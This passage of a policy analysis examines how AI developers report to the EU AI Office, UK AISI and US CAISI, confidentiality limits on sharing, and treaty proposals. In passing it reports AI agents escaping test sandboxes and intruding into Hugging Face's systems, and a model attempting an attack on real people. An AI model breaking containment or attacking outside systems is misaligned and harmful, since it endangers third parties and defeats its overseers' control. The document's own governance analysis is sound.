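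Arnold and Llerena propose ways to limit the burden. Authorities could accept a brief notice while a company is still containing an incident and ask for details later. Companies could report less urgent events periodically. The proposal would also let agencies adjust the list of reportable events, because some will become familiar and no longer need a report. Arnold and Llerena warn that badly designed duties can discourage safety work. A company that has to report only the risks its own assessments find has a reason to assess less. In the same way, a company that had searched less carefully than Anthropic would have had nothing to disclose.

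A duty that applies only to developers would also miss incidents such as AISI's own failure to contain agents that summer.

OpenAI has asked California to strengthen SB 53 by requiring companies to monitor models in training or testing for conduct that could breach another organisation's security and expose confidential information, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*. This would cover the stage at which both companies' agents escaped. But the quoted proposal is about monitoring, so unless California also changed its definition of a critical safety incident, a company could detect an intrusion like the one at Hugging Face and not have to tell the state.

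## Confidentiality and the passing of information between governments

OpenAI and Anthropic briefed the European Commission on the summer's intrusions before the intrusions became public, but the AI Act did not require the Commission to alert the UK or US government. Information that a company gives one of the three bodies can spread widely within that body's government. Governments mostly share testing methods and general findings with each other, and a government is more likely to get confidential details from the company than from another government.

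### The AI Office and Article 78

The AI Act's confidentiality rule binds the Commission, national authorities and everyone else who helps apply the Act, including outside experts who test models. Under the text in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 78 Confidentiality*, they must protect trade secrets and source code, national security, investigations and classified information. They may request only data that is strictly necessary, and must keep it secure and delete it once they no longer need it for its original purpose.

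Article 78(4) preserves the rights and duties of the Commission and member states to exchange information and issue warnings, including across borders, so Article 78 doesn't confine information to the AI Office. If a Model Report showed that a model was unusually good at attacking one brand of industrial controller, the Office could warn national authorities about the controller without passing on the report.

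The fifth paragraph allows the Commission to exchange confidential information with the "regulatory authorities" of countries outside the EU where this is necessary and consistent with international and trade agreements. The EU side must also have a confidentiality arrangement with those authorities that guarantees adequate protection.

Read literally, the word "regulatory" means the paragraph doesn't let the Commission send a Model Report to AISI or CAISI, even under a confidentiality arrangement, because neither is a regulator. Ofcom would fit the wording better than AISI, although AISI has far more expertise in testing models. The Commission could try to get round this limit by asking the company to agree, since the main risk is to the company's trade secrets.

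A post on the Oxford Law Blogs (2025) argues that Article 78 favours secrecy in practice, and proposes giving regulators access on confidential but enforceable terms. Article 78 has no clause saying that confidentiality must not hinder enforcement, although the post quotes it as having one. It lists the Act's "effective implementation" among the interests that confidentiality protects, so the imbalance towards secrecy looks somewhat worse than the post suggests.

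### AISI and freedom of information

No statute governs AISI, so it has no equivalent of Article 78. Its agreements with developers and the general law on confidential information determine what it may reveal.

AISI already passes findings to the security agencies within government, while regulators and businesses get a more general version. According to Westminster Brief, a minister told the House of Lords in June 2026 that, after AISI tested Mythos 5 and Fable 5, the government worked with the National Cyber Security Centre to advise companies and regulators on their defences. A bank could act on that advice without learning how Anthropic's safeguards work.

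AISI is part of a government department, so anyone can request its documents under the Freedom of Information Act 2000. Several exemptions could apply:

- **Section 41** covers information obtained from someone else, if releasing it would be a breach of confidence that they could take to court.
- **Section 43** covers trade secrets and information that would harm commercial interests if released.
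- **Section 24** covers information that the government needs to withhold to safeguard national security.
- **Section 23** covers information that comes from, or relates to, the security agencies.

Officials using section 43 or 24 must also weigh the public interest in disclosure. If a journalist asked for OpenAI's description of its safeguards, section 41 would be the natural ground for refusing. An AISI report on flaws its own tests found in those safeguards is less clearly information "obtained" from OpenAI, so officials might have to rely on section 43 or 24 and explain why secrecy serves the public better than disclosure.

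### CAISI, trade secrets and classification

CAISI's agreements with Anthropic and OpenAI are memoranda of understanding, according to Axios. Federal law adds protection that doesn't depend on those agreements. Under the Trade Secrets Act, an official who discloses a company's trade secrets without legal authority faces dismissal and up to a year in prison. The US Freedom of Information Act exempts trade secrets, confidential commercial information and properly classified material from its disclosure requirements.

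These rules protect a company's secrets more from the public than from the rest of the government. Specialists from other agencies take part in CAISI's tests, and its officials reportedly also answer to the White House.

Classification restricts the information further. Only people with the right clearance and a need to know can see the results of CAISI's classified tests. Officials with the authority to release the results must decide whether to share them with a foreign government, so CAISI's scientists could not send them to AISI without that approval, however closely the two institutes work together.

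| First recipient | Who else at home may learn of it | Possible foreign recipients | Main limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Office | Other Commission staff, national authorities, appointed experts | Regulators in countries with a confidentiality arrangement | Article 78 |
| AISI | Security agencies; regulators and businesses, as general advice | Partner institutes | Agreements with developers; law of confidence; national security |
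| CAISI | Other federal agencies, the White House | Partner institutes | Agreements with developers; Trade Secrets Act; classification |

### Agreements between the institutes

The British and American institutes have had the most ambitious arrangement. In April 2024 they agreed to test models jointly, exchange staff, and share research and access to models, according to a summary by the AI Security Institute. They jointly evaluated Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 later that year. Whittaker's *Government–industry collaboration to improve frontier AI model security* describes how both institutes worked with OpenAI and Anthropic on safeguards in 2025.

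Joint testing is easiest when the developer has agreements with both institutes and lets both see the same material. The 2024 agreement was of little help when a developer did not give both institutes access. In September 2026 Anthropic gave Mythos 5.1 to American organisations comparable to AISI but not to AISI itself, according to a Financial Times report cited in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. Even if an institute promises to share its access, the developer and its government can prevent this.

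The AI Office's link with the US institute was narrower from the start. In April 2024 the EU and the United States announced a dialogue between the two bodies on topics such as benchmarks, risks and technological trends. CAISI's 2025 mandate to resist foreign regulation made it an even less natural partner.

Britain signed a memorandum with Australia on 25 May 2026. The Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026) lists sharing information and expertise on new capabilities, risks and testing methods. The Australian institute was still being set up, so AISI probably had more knowledge to share at first.

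The Australian Government's *Memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety collaboration between Australia and Canada*, a similar agreement, shows how such memoranda can handle confidential material. Its published terms refer to information that the "disclosing participant" has agreed in writing to release, and they exclude personal information. The participants are governments, so if one of them passed on a developer's test results, the consent in that clause would come from the government. The developer would have a say only if its own agreement with that government gave it one.

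All three bodies also belong to an international network that began in San Francisco in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Its ten founding members included the European Commission, Britain, the United States, Japan, Kenya and Singapore. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The new name dropped "safety", as the British and American institutes had already done with theirs.

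The network works mainly on how to evaluate models. Its members met in Seoul in July 2026 to continue developing common practice. They have published a best-practice document, which the AI Security Institute introduces in *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement*.

### Methods, findings and company data

An institute can share its testing methods freely because it usually wrote them itself. These include how many attempts to give a model at a task, how to score partial success, and how to check whether a model has detected that it is being tested. Another institute can use them on any model without learning anything about a particular company.

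Company data includes a model's parameters, the design of its safeguards and records of known weaknesses. An institute has this data only because the developer provided it, and a leak could help a competitor or an attacker.

Findings fall between the two. AISI's finding that Mythos Preview could take over a simulated network showed what the model could do, but not how Anthropic had built it. AISI published the result, so the Commission could read it while it still had no access to the model. A working jailbreak is harder to share because it is both a testing method and a description of a weakness in one company's product.

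Developers can also pass findings from one government to another. A company that signed the EU's Code of Practice must include available reports by outside evaluators in the Model Report it sends to the AI Office. If AISI gives Anthropic a written report on a model before its release, Anthropic may therefore have to forward it to the AI Office, even though AISI itself has no duty to do so. Whether every informal vulnerability report counts is debatable. The Code's exception for national security secrets would not cover AISI's unclassified reports.

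### Access to Mythos in spring 2026

When AISI published its results in April, other governments wanted to learn from them, and the Commission wanted the model itself. Liz Kendall, the British technology secretary, said many countries were "extremely interested in working with us", according to ARY News' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

By 11 May, OpenAI had offered the EU access to its new model on its own initiative. The Commission had held four or five meetings with Anthropic, but spokesman Thomas Regnier said it was too early to say whether these would lead to access, according to tportal's *Bruxelles pregovara s OpenAI-jem i Anthropicom o pristupu AI modelima*. Anthropic turned down a meeting with members of the European Parliament and ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, reportedly because the invitation came at short notice. Regnier said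 the Commission would make sure it received access to Mythos, if needed, once the AI Office's powers began in August, according to IAPP's *OpenAI grants European Commission access to new model*.

The American government also had to approve access for the EU, and at first it opposed giving the model to foreign governments because it wanted to preserve America's technological lead, according to a CNBC report cited in StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială*. By early June Anthropic had offered ENISA access. The two sides then had to agree on how to keep the model secure in Europe, according to a source quoted in Agence Europe's *Anthropic offers ENISA access to its Mythos model*.

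The planned recipient was ENISA, not the AI Office. ENISA helps defend networks and does not enforce the AI Act's rules on models, so even if the negotiation had succeeded, the result would not have been a regulatory evaluation.

### Export controls and foreign evaluators

The American export controls of 12 June interrupted these talks. Anthropic needed a licence to give the models to any foreign person, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). On that wording, the controls covered AISI's testers in London as well as foreign customers.

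It is unclear whether AISI lost access. It had finished its pre-release tests of both models by then. On 16 June the minister told the Lords that the models were unavailable worldwide, but did not say whether this included AISI's testers. On 26 June the Commerce Department let Anthropic give Mythos 5 to a small group of vetted users, and on 30 June it lifted the controls, according to HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). Any interruption was short, because AISI was running Mythos 5 in its cyber evaluations again in July, when the model attempted an attack on real people (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, 2026).

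The controls came before the EU had access. The Irish Times' *Anthropic scrambles after Trump administration freezes its top AI models* (2026), a reprinted Financial Times article, states that the Commission had recently gained access. This probably refers to Anthropic's offer, because ENISA received Mythos 5 only on 10 September. The controls had ended 72 days earlier, so they can explain only part of the delay.

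Other institutes were also uneasy, and delegates at the Seoul meeting asked for earlier access to relevant American government information before Washington took similar steps, according to Yoo (2026), in *US Mythos restrictions unsettle AI safety institutes, South Korean official says*. Neither shared testing methods nor agreements with developers would give them this notice of a government's decisions.

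### Access after the controls ended

For about a month, the positions of Britain and the EU partly reversed.

| Model | AISI | ENISA |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview (April) | Tested in April | No access in spring |
| Mythos 5 (June) | Tested before release | Access from 10 September |
| GPT-6 Astra | Tested before release | Access by 10 September |
| Mythos 5.1 (1 September) | No access before release | No access as of 10 September |

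*Anthropic gives EU cybersecurity agency access to Mythos 5 AI model* (Newman, 2026) reports that ENISA already had access to GPT-5.6-Cyber. The AI Office's power to demand access had been in force for over five weeks when ENISA received Mythos 5, but the Commission attributed the access to its discussions with Anthropic. The power may have strengthened the Commission's position in those talks, though there is no public evidence that it did.

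Later in September, the White House's request to withhold new models from AISI made the problem look permanent. Keegan McBride of the Tony Blair Institute, a think tank, had already called it "unserious" to plan British AI strategy around AISI for more than two years. He argued that Washington increasingly treats its lead in AI as a security asset.

The Trump administration then dropped its request, according to a Telegraph report of 11 October relayed in The Straits Times' *US reverses course on Britain’s testing of AI models* (2026). AISI tested the model behind Mythos 5.2 and Fable 5.2 before its release in November, according to Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026), so the reversal had a practical effect. McBride's warning, however, was about the coming years.

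### Whether governments should share more

Sharing information could spare developers and governments some repeated work. AISI, CAISI and ENISA all examine models' cyber abilities, and each needs staff, computing power and secure facilities to do so. If one institute ran a standard set of attacks and shared the results, the others could spend their time on different risks. But they would have to trust the first institute's work, and some repetition is useful because a second team may find the first team's mistakes.

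The case for sharing warnings is stronger. The Commission complained in November that company reports gave it no overall view of the summer's incidents. An institute that had seen agents escape from one company's sandbox could tell its partners how they escaped without naming the company. The partners could then check whether other companies' agents were doing the same.

Leaks are the most obvious risk of sharing confidential files between governments. Suppose, for illustration, that each government holding a file has an independent 2% chance of leaking it in a given year. If ten governments hold it, the number of founding members of the network, the chance of at least one leak that year is 1 − 0.98^10, or about 18%. Real risks also differ between governments, and attackers will look for the one with the weakest security.

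*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, argues that security concerns should not prevent evaluations that matter for safety. It recommends common terms for levels of access. In "black-box" testing, evaluators see only a model's inputs and outputs. In "white-box" testing, they also see the model's internal workings, and "grey-box" testing falls in between. With shared terms, a developer could let partner governments query a model without giving any of them its parameters.

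Sharing may also make companies less candid. Anthropic gave AISI records of known weaknesses in its safeguards, which it might not have done if AISI routinely forwarded such records to the AI Office. Article 78 limits what the Commission may disclose, but does not prevent it from opening a case based on information from another government. Similarly, the proposed AI Incident Reporting Act would stop American authorities from using a company's report against it, but could not bind the EU.

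Passing companies' information between governments is less of a problem for companies that signed the EU Code of Practice, because they already owe the AI Office their relevant test results. The greatest danger is that it will discourage companies from discussing unconfirmed flaws early and informally. Partner institutes could reasonably agree not to forward what companies tell them in these conversations without the company's consent, unless people were in imminent danger.

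The University of Surrey recommends that governments negotiate access guarantees with each other instead of relying on commercial contracts. This would make them less dependent on companies' permission. But in September the obstacle for Britain was the American government's own request, so a guarantee would help only if Washington accepted limits on such requests.

CEPS (2026), a think tank in Brussels, wants the AI Office to be able to test models' offensive cyber capabilities itself, and criticises the weeks ENISA spent petitioning Anthropic for access. In-house testers would let the Office check what companies and other governments tell it. But experienced testers are not always enough, since AISI had them in September and still could not examine Mythos 5.1.

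## What international agreements require, and what is proposed

No AI treaty is in force yet, so none requires the EU, Britain or the United States to collect reports from developers or share them with other governments. The first binding AI treaty, the Council of Europe's framework convention, has 21 signatories but only one ratification. Companies have promised some disclosure under two voluntary schemes. Several proposals would go further by borrowing from the nuclear and chemical weapons treaties. Under those treaties, states use companies' records to prepare declarations that international inspectors can check.

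### The Council of Europe convention and its missing ratifications

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation with 46 member states and is separate from the EU. It opened its Framework Convention on AI for signature on 5 September 2024, and the EU, Britain and the United States signed that day. The EU ratified the convention on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026). No other signatory had ratified it by 23 October, according to the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence*.

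To enter into force, the convention needs five ratifications, at least three of them from member states of the Council of Europe. It then takes effect on the first day of the month after a three-month wait (Council of Europe, 2024). If the last ratification needed came on 10 January 2027, the wait would end on 10 April and the convention would take effect on 1 May.

The EU's ratification counts towards the five required, but not towards the three that must come from member states of the Council of Europe, because the EU is not a member state. In the Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), ministers from the EU countries concluded that only the Union should join, because the convention overlaps so heavily with existing EU law. This makes the three harder to reach, since it rules out 27 of the Council of Europe's 46 member states. Of the other 19, 15 have signed, including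 Britain, Norway, Switzerland and Ukraine.

EU member states could still join the convention later. The EU wants 27 votes in the Conference of the Parties, the body in which the convention's members will meet. If it doesn't get them, the Commission is to propose that the member states join as well. But the Conference will settle its voting rules only after the convention has entered into force, so this route can't supply the ratifications still needed for entry into force.

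A Council of Europe leaflet counts all G7 members among the signatories, but France, Germany and Italy are signatories only through the EU.

Britain has set no date for ratification. When a member of the House of Lords asked for one in June 2026, the minister, Baroness Lloyd, replied that the convention gives states broad discretion over how to implement it, including through regulation by sector (Westminster Brief). The United States signed under President Biden, but President Trump told the UN General Assembly on 22 September 2026 that his country rejects any "globalist scheme" to control AI (Karadeglija, 2026, *Canada joins calls for stronger oversight of AI*). American ratification therefore looks unlikely before 2029.

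Under the law of treaties, a state that has signed but not ratified a treaty must not act in a way that would defeat the treaty's object and purpose. According to Portfolio's *Aláírni könnyű, betartani már nehezebb* (2026), the lawyer Mujib Jimoh calls the convention "expressive hard law" because it has the form of a binding treaty but for now works mainly as a signal. Governments that sign gain a reputation for supporting human rights, and they avoid scrutiny by the Conference until they ratify.

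### What the convention would require of states

Five of the convention's articles bear on reporting:

- **Article 8** requires adequate transparency and oversight, suited to the context and the risk.
- **Article 14** requires states to have measures ensuring that relevant information about AI systems that could significantly affect human rights is on record and reaches the bodies authorised to see it.
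- **Article 16** requires measures to identify, assess, prevent and reduce risks. These include documentation and, where appropriate, testing before first use.
- **Article 24** requires each state to report to the Conference within two years of joining, and periodically after that.
- **Article 26** requires independent oversight with the necessary powers, expertise and resources.

None of these articles requires a company to file anything with an international body. The Article 24 report describes what the state has done, in a format the Conference will choose. A government could write it without quoting any company documents.

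The convention does not cover national defence, and states need not apply it to activities that protect their national security. States must address the risks that private companies create, but they may choose how. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) accepts voluntary measures as one way. Hoxtell (2025), in *Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, expects the exemption of most private-sector activity to limit the convention's effectiveness. "Exemption" is slightly too strong, since the duty to address private-sector risks remains binding, but a state could meet that duty with little more than an agreement with industry.

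A company's reports to the three bodies would help a government comply to very different degrees.

| Recipient | How the reports could help | What limits their value |
|---|---|---|
| AI Office | The EU has declared that it will apply the convention to companies through the AI Act, so Model Reports and incident reports are evidence of risk management and oversight | Many of the reported risks concern security more than human rights |
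| AISI | Voluntary testing could count as a measure addressing companies' risks | Britain has not ratified; AISI has no powers over companies and does not focus on bias or freedom of speech |
| CAISI | The same argument would apply if the United States ratified | Its work is mainly about national security, which states may leave out |

The EU's decision provides that the EU will implement the convention only through the AI Act and other EU law, so the convention adds no paperwork for a company that already reports to the AI Office.

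AISI might just qualify as an oversight body under Article 26. The explanatory report allows such a body to be part of a government department if it is functionally independent. The requirement for "necessary powers" is harder to meet, because a developer can refuse to give AISI access to a model.

The convention also has a research exemption, but it does not cover tests that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. Commission officials' argument about the agents that escaped from OpenAI's and Anthropic's tests is closer to this wording than to the AI Act's. Under the convention, a test that could expose people's private data might not be exempt. States would also have to exchange relevant information, as appropriate, about risks that arise in research, even when the research is exempt.

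### The Seoul commitments and the G7 questionnaire

Companies made their most specific promises to governments at the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024. Sixteen developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments there, and four more joined later. The signatories include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI, xAI and the Chinese company Zhipu.

Each company promised to publish a safety framework before the next summit, in Paris in February 2025. The framework had to define the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable. Each company also promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. Companies would share details too sensitive to publish "as appropriate" with trusted actors, including their home governments.

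For most leading developers, including Anthropic, the home government is the US government. Anthropic therefore didn't clearly break this promise when it withheld Mythos 5.1 from the UK AISI, although the promise came out of a summit that Britain co-hosted.

By the end of 2025, METR had counted published frameworks from 12 of the 20 signatories. Its count did not include IBM or Mistral AI, but both have signed the EU's Code of Practice, which requires a framework for systemic-risk models. Under the Code, a regulator can now follow up on these companies' promise, which previously had no enforcer.

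A published framework also doesn't guarantee timely information about each model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published its first safety document for the model about three weeks later. That August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of breaking its Seoul commitments. Google denied the accusation. The commitments set no deadline for publishing test results and named nobody to settle such a dispute.

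Separately, the G7 countries agreed a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI in October 2023, as part of the Hiroshima Process. The OECD began collecting reports under the code in February 2025. Organisations answer questions in seven areas: how they assess risks, how they manage risks and security, what they disclose about their systems, how they govern themselves and handle incidents, how they label AI-generated content, what safety research they fund, and how their work benefits society.

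Twenty organisations filed in the first round in April 2025, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and many Japanese companies, such as NTT and Fujitsu. Meta and xAI did not file. The OECD publishes the answers but does not audit them.

The questionnaire is the closest thing in use to treaty-aligned reporting, because many governments can use a single filing to follow up on a shared commitment. But it asks mostly about a company's general practices, and the answers are public, so a company is unlikely to describe a jailbreak it hasn't fixed yet. OpenAI and Anthropic have allowed AISI to describe such jailbreaks in confidence.

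### How nuclear and chemical treaties use company reports

Under the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons accept checks by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). These start with the company or laboratory that operates a plant. It measures its nuclear material, records every delivery and shipment, and periodically counts what it has. The accounts rest on one equation:

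material unaccounted for = opening stock + additions − removals − closing stock

Suppose a plant starts the year with 300 kg of plutonium, receives 40 kg, ships 55 kg and counts 284.6 kg at the end. The unaccounted amount is 300 + 40 − 55 − 284.6 = 0.4 kg. Inspectors ask whether measurement error can explain the difference. They treat 8 kg of plutonium as roughly enough to make a bomb.

The operator of a nuclear plant reports on its uranium and plutonium to a national or regional authority, which sends the accounts to the IAEA. The agency's inspectors visit the plant to check the accounts against the material. In the EU, the authority that collects these reports is the European Commission. A treaty might one day give the AI Office a similar role for AI models.

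The Chemical Weapons Convention applies a similar method to an industry with thousands of private plants. Each member state has a national authority that deals with the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). American companies file their reports with the Bureau of Industry and Security, the same office that proposed quarterly reports on AI models in 2024. Reports on the previous year are due by 28 February, and the government's declaration to the OPCW is due by 31 March.

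Phosgene shows how the Chemical Weapons Convention's thresholds work. Armies used it as a poison gas in the First World War, and factories now use it to make plastics. A plant that produces more than 30 tonnes a year must declare it, but international inspectors can make routine visits only to plants that produce more than 200 tonnes. A member state that suspects cheating can also demand a "challenge inspection" anywhere on another member's territory, though none has done so since the convention took effect in 1997.

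| Step | Nuclear | Chemical | AI today |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company report | Accounts of nuclear material | Annual production figures | Model Reports and notifications in the EU; voluntary disclosure to AISI and CAISI |
| National or regional authority | National regulator; European Commission in the EU | National authority | AI Office; no equivalent regulator in Britain or the US federal government |
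| International recipient | IAEA | OPCW | None |
| International inspection | Routine visits, with wider access in some states | Routine visits and challenge inspections | None |

Under both treaties, a company that files false figures breaks its own country's law, and its government is accountable to the other members. Britain and the United States could sign an AI treaty modelled on these, but they would first need laws requiring developers to report.

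### Where the comparison with AI fails

Plutonium is hard to make, and stealing it reduces the amount left behind. A thief can copy a model's parameters without changing the original, so no equation like the one used to account for nuclear material can show that a model has leaked.

Regulators also lack a good unit for measuring AI capability. Thirty tonnes of phosgene are as dangerous now as in 1997, but developers keep finding ways to build more capable models with the same amount of computing. A treaty with fixed computing thresholds would need frequent revision, and states usually revise treaties slowly.

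Computer chips are a better parallel because advanced AI chips are physical objects made by a small number of manufacturers, and large training runs need buildings full of them. Inspectors could count the chips and compare a company's declared training runs with the computing capacity and electricity it used. They would still struggle to tell what the chips had computed, because the same chips can train a dangerous model or serve ordinary customers.

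The chemical convention also clearly prohibits its members from ever making or using chemical weapons. Governments have no comparable agreement on which AI models to prohibit. Without one, inspectors could establish whether a company's declaration was accurate, but not whether the model was acceptable.

Even a well-designed system can miss what a state chooses not to declare. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret nuclear weapons programme alongside the sites it declared. The IAEA then developed an additional protocol that gives inspectors wider rights of access, but it applies only in states that accept it. An AI treaty that relied on companies' declarations would have the same weakness.

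### Three treaty designs

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) would give the most power to bodies like AISI and CAISI. A network of national institutes would audit any model trained with more than a set amount of compute, along with the company's information security and internal governance. The institutes could pause development if they found the risks unacceptable. This would use existing expertise, but it would turn AISI into an authority that companies may be reluctant to confide in.

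*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack, Reuel and colleagues, 2023) proposes an international organisation that would certify countries instead of companies. The organisation would check whether a country's regulator enforces agreed standards, much as the UN's aviation agency audits national oversight of air safety. Members could refuse imports that depend on AI from uncertified countries and restrict exports of AI inputs, such as chips, to those countries. In the EU, the auditors would examine the AI Office's work and rarely need files from companies such as OpenAI. The United States would currently have trouble qualifying because its federal evaluators work by agreement with companies and their framework is secret.

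The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian group that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, published a much stricter draft agreement in November 2025. The agreement would ban training runs above 10^24 operations, a tenth of the AI Act's threshold for systemic risk, and monitor those above 10^22. States would have to register any cluster with more computing capacity than 16 Nvidia H100 chips.

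At half their peak speed, 16 such chips would take about four years to reach the banned level but only about two weeks to reach the monitored one. The draft would therefore cover quite small projects, including those of many universities and ordinary businesses. Its supporters accept that burden because they think a single undetected project could be catastrophic. A government that doesn't share this view has little reason to agree to such intrusive checks.

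### Canada's Technology Stability Board

Canada's proposal has more political support than any of these drafts but much less detail. In September 2026, Prime Minister Mark Carney called for a global "technology stability" body, according to CityNews' *As the debate over AI's safety rages on around the world* (2026). Its model is the Financial Stability Board, which monitors the global financial system and makes recommendations to governments.

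Evan Solomon, Canada's AI minister, discussed the idea with his G7 counterparts on 22 September. He said the board would evaluate models before release to make sure they work as intended, according to Narcity's *Minister says he's working with G7 to set up AI safety organization*. This goes well beyond the role of the Financial Stability Board, which has no binding powers and doesn't approve banks' products. National supervisors collect confidential data from the largest banks and pool some of it through an international hub.

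Copying the hub would probably be easier than creating an international testing laboratory. The AI Office, AISI and CAISI could each keep their own relationship with developers and send the board agreed facts, such as the number of escapes from test environments. With those reports, the board could have noticed in the summer of 2026 that two companies' agents were breaking into outside systems. The board would still depend on what the three bodies knew and were allowed to share.

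On the day Solomon spoke to the G7 ministers, Canada and 19 other countries, including Germany, Norway, South Africa and Turkey, issued a statement at the UN. According to Karadeglija, they asked governments to explore an institution that could "set standards, enable verification, and convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". Uuk reports that the open letter calling for full enforcement of the AI Act also asked EU leaders to back Canada's board.

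By 3 December the board still did not exist. Solomon said it was urgently needed but did not say whether governments had agreed to set it up, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026).

### The EU's renewed push

The EU revived its campaign for a global pact after the American elections in November 2026. It hopes that a weakened President Trump and voters' anger at technology companies will make agreement more likely, according to a Financial Times report summarised by Uuk. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen saw an opportunity to work with Congress but said it would take time. Commissioner Virkkunen is pursuing the subject through the G7, the G20 and the UN, and argues that incidents like the Hugging Face intrusion often cross borders.

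The new Congress has a limited role in making a treaty, because the president negotiates treaties and the Senate approves them by a two-thirds majority. Congress could help more by passing a domestic reporting law such as the FRONTIER Act. The United States would then have the national part of a treaty system in place before any international agreement.

In November, the European Parliament voted 405 to 133 for a resolution asking for an agreement modelled on nuclear non-proliferation, according to The Brussels Times' *MEPs push for stricter AI oversight in European democracy and governance*. The resolution does not bind the Commission or the member states. EU leaders held their first in-depth discussion of AI in Dublin the same month and will return to it on 5 February 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU pushes €500b tech sovereignty plan as AI faces 2027 reckoning*. The Commission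 has not published a draft treaty, so it is unclear whether the agreement would include company reports.

### Secrecy, verification and the two leading powers

Companies and security agencies object that an international body would leak secrets. A chemical plant can cover equipment that is unrelated to an inspection, and the Chemical Weapons Convention has detailed rules on confidentiality. A model's parameters are harder to protect because inspectors may need to test them. One answer is to keep the parameters with the developer and tell the international body only that a model crossed a threshold, who tested it and what they concluded. Other governments would then have to trust the national testers, so the arrangement suits allies better than rivals.

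Verification is the harder problem. Supporters of a treaty can fairly point out that the nuclear system is useful even though it has never been able to detect everything, because cheating on a large scale is difficult and risky. This argument holds for the biggest training runs, which need a great deal of hardware and power. It is much weaker for small models with dangerous skills and for stolen copies, and I don't expect any treaty based on compute alone to control them.

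American reluctance affects every proposal because most of the leading developers are American. The United States is also trying to expand a rival AI alliance of its own, which European governments have been slow to embrace, according to Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026). Other countries could start without the United States, and the AI Office can already demand information from American companies that sell in Europe. But, as happened with Mythos 5.1, a company can keep its newest model in the United States, where no European law or treaty applies to it.

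Some people in the industry are also wary. In September, several heads of leading American companies called for slower development. Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian developer Cohere, warned against letting a few Silicon Valley companies set the standards and "pull up the ladder behind them", CityNews reports. A treaty that exempted smaller developers from most reporting would partly address this concern.

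China had no part in drafting the Council of Europe convention and could join only after it enters into force, with the unanimous consent of its members. In July 2025 China proposed a world AI cooperation organisation. Critics of a Western treaty argue that it would slow down its members while Chinese developers carried on. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty partly counters this argument, because it took effect in 1970 without China or France, and both joined in 1992. But the United States and the Soviet Union, the two leading nuclear powers, were members from the start. An AI treaty without the United States and China would lack the two countries whose companies build the most capable models.

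## How reports to several bodies are reconciled

No international body receives a common report on AI models, so developers have to reconcile different governments' requirements themselves. The largest developers write one factual account of a model and adapt it for each recipient. This works well for test results and security measures, but badly where laws define danger differently.

### A release calendar for one model

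A hypothetical Californian developer has annual revenue above $500 million. It has signed the whole EU Code of Practice, has testing agreements with CAISI and AISI, and takes part in the White House's voluntary framework. In January 2027 it plans its first model above the AI Act's threshold, to be trained using 2 × 10^26 operations. It wants to release the model to trusted partners on 15 September and to the public in the EU, Britain and the United States on 5 October. The calendar assumes that the rules of December 2026 still apply.

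| Date | Filing or access period | Recipient | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 January 2027 | The company settles its training plan and knows the model will pass 10^25 operations | None | Starts the two-week EU notice period |
| By 18 January | Notification of the model | European Commission | AI Act |
| By 15 February | Approval of the Safety and Security Framework | Internal | Code of Practice |
| By 22 February | Unredacted Framework | AI Office | Code of Practice |
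| 1 March | Training starts; the company's state safety framework is on its website | Public | State law |
| 16 August to 14 September | Early access of up to 30 days | US federal agencies | Voluntary, under Executive Order 14409 |
| 7 September to 4 October | 20 business days of testing | Outside evaluators, AISI and CAISI | Code of Practice for the outside evaluators; agreements for AISI and CAISI |
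| By 30 September | First quarterly summary of risks from internal use | California's Office of Emergency Services | State law |
| By 5 October | Model Report | AI Office | Code of Practice |
| By 5 October | Summary of training content | Public | AI Act |
| By 5 October | Transparency report on the model | Public | State law |
| By 26 October | Full Model Report, if the company sent only an interim one at release | AI Office | Code of Practice |
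| By 31 December | Second quarterly summary | California's Office of Emergency Services | State law |
| From 1 January 2028 | Safety framework and annual independent audit | Illinois and the public | State law |
| By 5 April 2028 | Update to the Model Report, unless an exception applies | AI Office | Code of Practice |
| By 5 October 2028 | Reassessment of the Framework | Internal; the AI Office receives any update | Code of Practice |

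The testing period comes from the Code, which recommends giving evaluators at least 20 business days, according to *Frontier AI safety regulations*, a guide for laboratory staff (Kodama and Chen, 2026). The company in the example chooses to offer AISI and CAISI the same period. The calendar leaves out incident reports because the company can't know in advance when incidents will happen.

The Commission learns of the model 260 days before its public release, the US federal agencies 50 days before and the UK's AISI 28 days before. But the AI Office starts with documents rather than the model, which is where the American and British testers start.

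The early release in September could disrupt this schedule. If one of the trusted partners is in the EU, giving it the model might count as placing the model on the EU market. The Model Report would then be due on 15 September, before the outside evaluators finish.

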